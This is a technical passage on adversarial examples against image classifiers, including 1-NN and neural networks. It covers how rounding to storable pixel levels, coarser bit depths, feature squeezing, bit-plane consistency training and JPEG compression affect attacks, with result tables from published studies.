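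Bonnet and colleagues remark that the simplest defence against most published attacks would be to check whether the input is quantised. This also works for 1-NN, because a program that rejects any input off the grid of permitted levels blocks every perturbation of a storable image by less than one quantisation step.

### Why rounding undoes small perturbations

The fast gradient sign method changes every value by the same amount, so rounding to nearest either removes or enlarges the whole perturbation. Other attacks change some values more than others, and rounding keeps only the larger changes. Bonnet and colleagues calculated that, on average, rounding shrinks a perturbation in a random direction if its root mean square change is below about 0.28 of a level, and enlarges it if the change is above that. The root mean square change is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of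 values.

Suppose the changes to the 268,203 values of a 299 by 299 pixel image are normally distributed with a root mean square of 0.2 of a level. Only changes larger than half a level, or 2.5 standard deviations, survive rounding, so about 1.2% of the values move by a full level and the rest return to their original values. With a root mean square of 0.1, half a level is five standard deviations, and rounding restores the entire original image in about six cases out of seven.

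The most efficient L2 perturbation against a linear classifier changes each value in proportion to its weight. If the weights follow a bell curve and the root mean square change is 0.2, 1.2% of the changes survive rounding. These are the changes to the values with the largest weights, but together they shift the score by only 18% of the original amount, so an attack that needed the full shift fails.

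The attacker can do much better by choosing which values to move. Moving the 9.6% of values with the largest weights by one full level shifts the score by the original amount. The root mean square change rises from 0.2 to 0.31 of a level, and the resulting image can be stored. The same figures apply to 1-NN with two training examples if the differences between the examples follow a bell curve, because these differences act as the weights.

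### Choosing how to round

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran their attack with fractional values and then rounded each value to the nearest level. If rounding weakened the attack too much, they searched nearby storable images by changing one value at a time. This search never failed in their experiments. In one extreme case, they fooled Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit raises an even value by one level and lowers an odd one, so the attacker could not choose the direction of each change.

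Bonnet and colleagues round each value that the attack produces either down or up to a whole number. If the attack raised a value from 100 to 100.3, for example, they choose between 100 and 101. Trying every combination is impossible, so they use the network's gradient to estimate how much each choice helps the attack and weigh this against the added distortion. They then use the gradient to rank the values, and a binary search finds how many have to move to produce a wrong label. On ImageNet, the search took at most 18 checks with the network.

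With the method, the fast gradient sign attack on ResNet-18, a small ImageNet network, succeeded about as often as it did with fractional values, and 10 percentage points more often at one perturbation size. The method slightly weakened three stronger attacks, whereas rounding to nearest made them ineffective. In one example with a larger network, ResNet-50, saving an attacked picture of a street sign as a PNG restored the label "street sign". With the chosen rounding, the network classified the picture as a doormat, although the root mean square change was only 0.32 of a level.

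Zhu and colleagues use a simpler rule and round each fractional value up or down according to the sign of the gradient. If the classifier's label is still correct, a second stage moves some of the most influential values by another level. The table gives success rates on ImageNet for Carlini and Wagner's attack with different ways of rounding, without their search afterwards.

| Network | Rounding to nearest | Truncation | Rounding by gradient | With second stage |
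|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 24.6% | 82.0% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 79.0% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| VGG16 | 33.7% | 75.3% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Truncation probably does better than rounding to nearest because it enlarges tiny decreases instead of cancelling them. The choice mattered far less when Zhu and colleagues made adversarial images with one network and tried them on another, where their method raised the success rate by only about one percentage point on average.

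### How much larger the perturbation has to be

Another option is to round during the attack, so that later steps can correct for the effects of rounding. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) rounds to nearest after every step and lengthens steps that rounding would shrink or cancel. On ImageNet, this attack needed an average L2 change of 71 levels. Rounding at every step without adjusting the step length needed 82, and rounding only at the end needed 365.

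They also ran several attacks with and without the restriction to storable images. The table gives average L2 changes in grey levels, first with fractional values and then with whole ones. The DDN attack enlarges the perturbation while the classifier's label is correct and shrinks it once the label is wrong.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 492 → 495 | 143 → 143 | 349 → 434 |
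| DDN | 360 → 360 | 51 → 54 | 71 → 110 |
| *Walking on the Edge* | 344 → 349 | 46 → 77 | 41 → 71 |

All these attacks succeeded on at least 97% of images in both versions. In another setting, with a single run of 100 steps, the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 97% to 87%.

The effect of rounding varies so much because the average change per value does. Dividing the L2 change by the square root of the number of values gives the root mean square change. For the attack in the last row, with fractional values, this is 12 levels on MNIST, 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 on ImageNet. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, which hardly matters next to 12 levels but is larger than most of the changes on ImageNet. The storable version on ImageNet is still tiny. Its L2 change of 71 levels can alter at most 71², or about 5,000, of the 268,203 values, which is 1.9%.

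Whole-level changes can still leave statistical traces. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) looked for them with steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images. The best detector recognised 93.3% of the storable adversarial images from one attack, with a 5% false alarm rate on ordinary images. The attacker can respond as people who hide messages do, by placing changes where they are hard to detect statistically. The most effective way of doing this cut detection to 20.7%, but raised the average L2 change from 84 to 232 levels. It also raised an attack's chance of fooling both the network and the detector from 6% to about 70%.

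### What carries over to 1-NN

For 1-NN with two training examples, a and b, a storable attack exists whenever a sub-step attack does. Suppose a storable image x is closer to a, and some sub-step perturbation brings it closer to b. Each feature's effect on the distance margin is proportional to its change, so moving each feature a full level in the harmful direction, wherever the scale allows, lowers the margin by even more. The resulting storable image therefore also gets b's label. A storable value that can rise or fall by a fraction of a level can also do so by a whole level, so the ends of the scale don't block the attack.

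The attacker makes the fewest changes by moving the features in which a and b differ most. For 1-NN with two examples, the formula gives each change's effect exactly, whereas the methods of Bonnet and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues have to estimate it from a gradient.

With more training examples, fractional changes can succeed where whole-level changes of similar size fail. Suppose a database of two-pixel images has circles at (106, 103) and (106, 96) and a cross at (107, 100), and the query is (100, 100). Its squared distances are 45 and 52 to the circles and 49 to the cross, so 1-NN predicts "circle". At (100.6, 99.5), the squared distance is 41.41 to each circle and 41.21 to the cross, so the label flips. Yet 1-NN predicts "circle" for all nine storable images within one level of the query, because the cross's Voronoi cell has a narrow tip that passes between them. An attacker limited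 to whole levels has to raise the first pixel by three, because changes of up to two levels achieve at best a tie.

On real test images, rounding should increase the perturbation needed to attack 1-NN by only a small fraction, because the average flipping radii are large. The exact L2 average for MNIST was 380 levels. An attacker can allow for rounding errors by going slightly past the boundary. With two training examples and independent, uniform errors, a perturbation that goes one level past the boundary in L2 survives rounding more than 99.9% of the time. Where several cell walls meet, the perturbation has to clear all of them, so it must be somewhat larger. This is only an estimate, because nobody appears to have measured how much rounding increases the perturbation needed against 1-NN on real images.

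### Reducing an image to 16 levels

If ordinary rounding removes weak attacks, coarser rounding might remove stronger ones. With 4 bits per value instead of 8, a program divides the 256 grey levels into 16 cells, each 16 levels wide. It could replace all values from 96 to 111 with 104, and those from 112 to 127 with 120. Raising a value from 100 to 101 then has no effect, but raising one from 111 to 112 changes the rounded value by 16 levels.

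Suppose an image of CIFAR-10's size has its 3,072 values evenly spread over the 16 positions within their cells. If every value rises by one level, one value in 16, or 192 in total, crosses into the next cell and jumps by 16 levels. The total increase is 192 × 16 = 3,072 levels, the same as without coarser rounding.

Each increase changes the distance margin in a nearest-neighbour comparison in proportion to the difference between the two training images at that value. If those differences are unrelated to where the query's values lie in their cells, the few large jumps have the same average effect on the margin as the many small ones. The same holds for larger changes, such as raising every value by 8 levels, which moves half of them by 16.

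The defence makes an L2 attack easier. An attacker who knows the thresholds can leave the other 2,880 values alone, since raising them does nothing. This reduces the L2 size of the perturbation from 55.4 levels to √192, or 13.9, without changing its average effect on the margin.

The result depends on how many values lie close to a threshold. If half the values were 111, raising the whole image by one level would raise that half by 16 levels and the average by 8 instead of 1. The defence helps only if fewer values lie just below a threshold than if the values were evenly spread.

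When MNIST images are rounded to 1 bit per pixel, the only threshold lies between 127 and 128, while most pixels are close to black or white. With the usual MNIST budget of 76.5 levels, an attacker can't move a fully black or fully white pixel across the threshold, so only the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes can be changed. If 2% of the pixels were dark greys within reach of the threshold, raising every pixel by 76 levels would increase the average rounded value by only about 5 levels.

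Coarser rounding can't extend the half-step guarantee to every storable image. No matter how a program groups the levels, some threshold falls between two neighbouring storable values, and at least one of them is within half a level of it. A change slightly larger than half a level can push that value across the threshold, and the rounded value then jumps by much more than one level.

### Rounding the training images too

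A 1-NN classifier can round only the query, or both the query and the images in its database. The table compares these options for a database of one circle and one cross, where all pixels within an image have the same value. It gives the L∞ flipping radius at the circle, in levels.

| Circle | Cross | No coarser rounding | Only the query rounded | Both rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 116 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
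| 100 | 117 | 8.5 | 12 | 12 |
| 100 | 109 | 4.5 | 12 | no radius, because the images become identical |

In the first row, the circle is next to a threshold, so coarser rounding makes it less robust. In the second row, the circle is farther from the threshold than it was from the old boundary, so the robustness radius grows.

In the third row, rounding only the query makes the classifier mislabel one of its own training images, despite the apparent improvement in radius to 12. When the query is the cross itself, its value of 109 becomes 104, which is closer to the circle's 100 than to the stored 109. Rounding the stored images as well makes the circle and the cross identical, so no rule based on distance can tell them apart.

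Rounding the database as well as the query is usually safer for accuracy. An unaltered training image is then at distance zero from its stored copy and can be misclassified only if an image of another class rounds to the same values. This is unlikely at 16 levels in a collection like CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image. An attacker can still push values across rounding thresholds.

### Feature squeezing and adaptive attacks

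Xu, Evans and Qi (2018), in *Feature Squeezing*, use coarser rounding to detect attacks on neural networks. The network classifies the original image and one or more simplified copies, such as one with fewer levels and one that has been smoothed. If the outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the program flags the image as adversarial. *Feature Squeezing* reports that MNIST digits look much the same with 1 bit per pixel, and that 4 bits per channel are enough for colour images. Going from 8 bits per channel to 4 cuts the number of possible colours by a factor of 16³, or 4,096.

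Feature squeezing worked against attackers who did not take it into account. Addepalli and colleagues recount that Warren He and colleagues, working from an earlier version, defeated it in 2017 with images that remain adversarial after squeezing. Each image and its squeezed copy get similar wrong outputs, so the program raises no alarm.

Other researchers reduced an image's bit depth or compressed it as a JPEG, then had a network classify only the simplified image. Such a defence can look stronger than it is because standard attacks get no useful gradient from rounding, just as they get none from a nearest-neighbour vote. Addepalli and colleagues report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke these defences in 2018.

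An attacker can get around the missing gradient by rounding normally when running the network, but treating rounding as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient. This works because the rounded image follows the original on average. In the 16-level example, shifting the original by one level makes one value in 16 jump by 16 levels, which is an average change of one level. An attacker doesn't need a gradient for 1-NN, because they can calculate which values can cross a threshold and how much each crossing changes the margin.

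Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested defences of this kind, including versions that choose the permitted values to suit the dataset. All gave poor protection against strong attacks. They conclude from their theoretical analysis that the approach is unlikely to work except on the simplest datasets, which fits the difference between near-binary digits and photographs.

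### Training for consistency across bit planes

Addepalli and colleagues use coarse images only during training. A bit plane is the pattern formed by one binary digit of every pixel, and the high bit planes contain the rough outlines of a picture. For CIFAR-10, they add random noise of up to 8 levels to each value as dither, then keep only the top three bit planes. Training penalises differences between the network's outputs for the coarse and original images. The trained network classifies ordinary 8-bit images, so no rounding step hides the gradient from an attacker.

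The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under a 1,000-step L∞ attack. The attack can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10, 25.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 76.5 on MNIST.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% → 0.0% | 92.0% → 0.3% | 99.2% → 0.0% |
| Bit-plane consistency | 82.4% → 34.4% | 87.2% → 67.7% | 99.1% → 85.7% |
| Adversarial | 82.7% → 47.0% | 87.5% → 79.1% | 99.3% → 94.1% |

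The method is less robust than adversarial training, but on CIFAR-10 it took about a quarter of the time per pass through the data. Rounding contributes little to its success. When Addepalli and colleagues replaced the coarse images with images containing random noise of up to 8 levels, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was still 31.9%. Most of the benefit seems to come from training the network to give similar outputs for similar images.

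They also tried to break their own defence. One attack used the training penalty in its objective, and another favoured images with small values in the low bits. Neither lowered accuracy noticeably. Starting the standard attack from 1,000 random points lowered accuracy on a sample of images only from 35.6% to 34.9%. For a variant with a different penalty, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 24.8% after just 100 restarts, so the variant's apparent robustness came partly from misleading gradients. All these accuracies are upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them further.

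Plain 1-NN has no weights to train, so it can't use this method directly. A 1-NN classifier that compares neural network embeddings could use it to train the network.

### JPEG compression

JPEG also rounds coarsely, but it rounds the strengths of frequencies instead of pixel values. It splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by the strengths of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to fine. It divides each strength by a step size and rounds the result. The steps are usually larger for fine patterns, and lowering the quality setting makes them all larger. Adversarial perturbations often consist of faint, fine patterns, which this rounding tends to remove.

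But the fine patterns also contain real detail. *Countering Adversarial Examples* reports that standard JPEG can't balance removing the perturbation against keeping that detail well, because lower quality settings remove more of the perturbation but also lose features of ordinary images. It proposes studying how perturbations are distributed over the 64 frequencies and adjusting the compression accordingly.

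Attackers adapted by choosing how to round the frequencies. In *On Generating JPEG Adversarial Images*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2021) use the network's gradient for each frequency to decide whether to round up or down. The result is already a JPEG image, so saving it doesn't undo the attack. In *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas also treat rounding as part of making the adversarial image.

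The argument about thresholds also applies to 1-NN here. For grey images, converting pixels to frequencies is a rotation if the frequencies are scaled suitably. It preserves every Euclidean distance, so before rounding, 1-NN gives the same labels on frequencies as on pixels. In photographs, most of the numbers for fine patterns are close to zero, in the middle of a rounding cell, so rounding removes small changes to them. An attacker can instead target numbers near a threshold, or change the smooth patterns, for which JPEG uses smaller rounding steps.

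### Sound, tables and embeddings

The half-step guarantee for 1-NN at its training examples holds for any data whose feature values lie on a grid, not just images, provided the distance doesn't mix features and no identical examples have conflicting labels. Each feature can have its own step. In a table of ages in whole years and incomes in whole dollars, the guarantee covers simultaneous changes of less than half a year in age and less than half a dollar in income, whatever weights the distance gives the two columns.

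A 16-bit sound recording has the same step as a 16-bit image, 1/65,535 of the full range. One second of sound at 16,000 samples per second has 16,000 features, so a perturbation that changes each feature by less than one step can have an L2 norm of up to 126 steps.

Embeddings are different because an attacker usually changes the input, not the embedding. Suppose a search system stores embeddings with 8 bits per number and compares them with the embedding of a new photograph. The network's output for that photograph can lie anywhere between two levels, including right next to a rounding threshold. Even if the system rounds this output, a small change to the photograph can move the output across the threshold.
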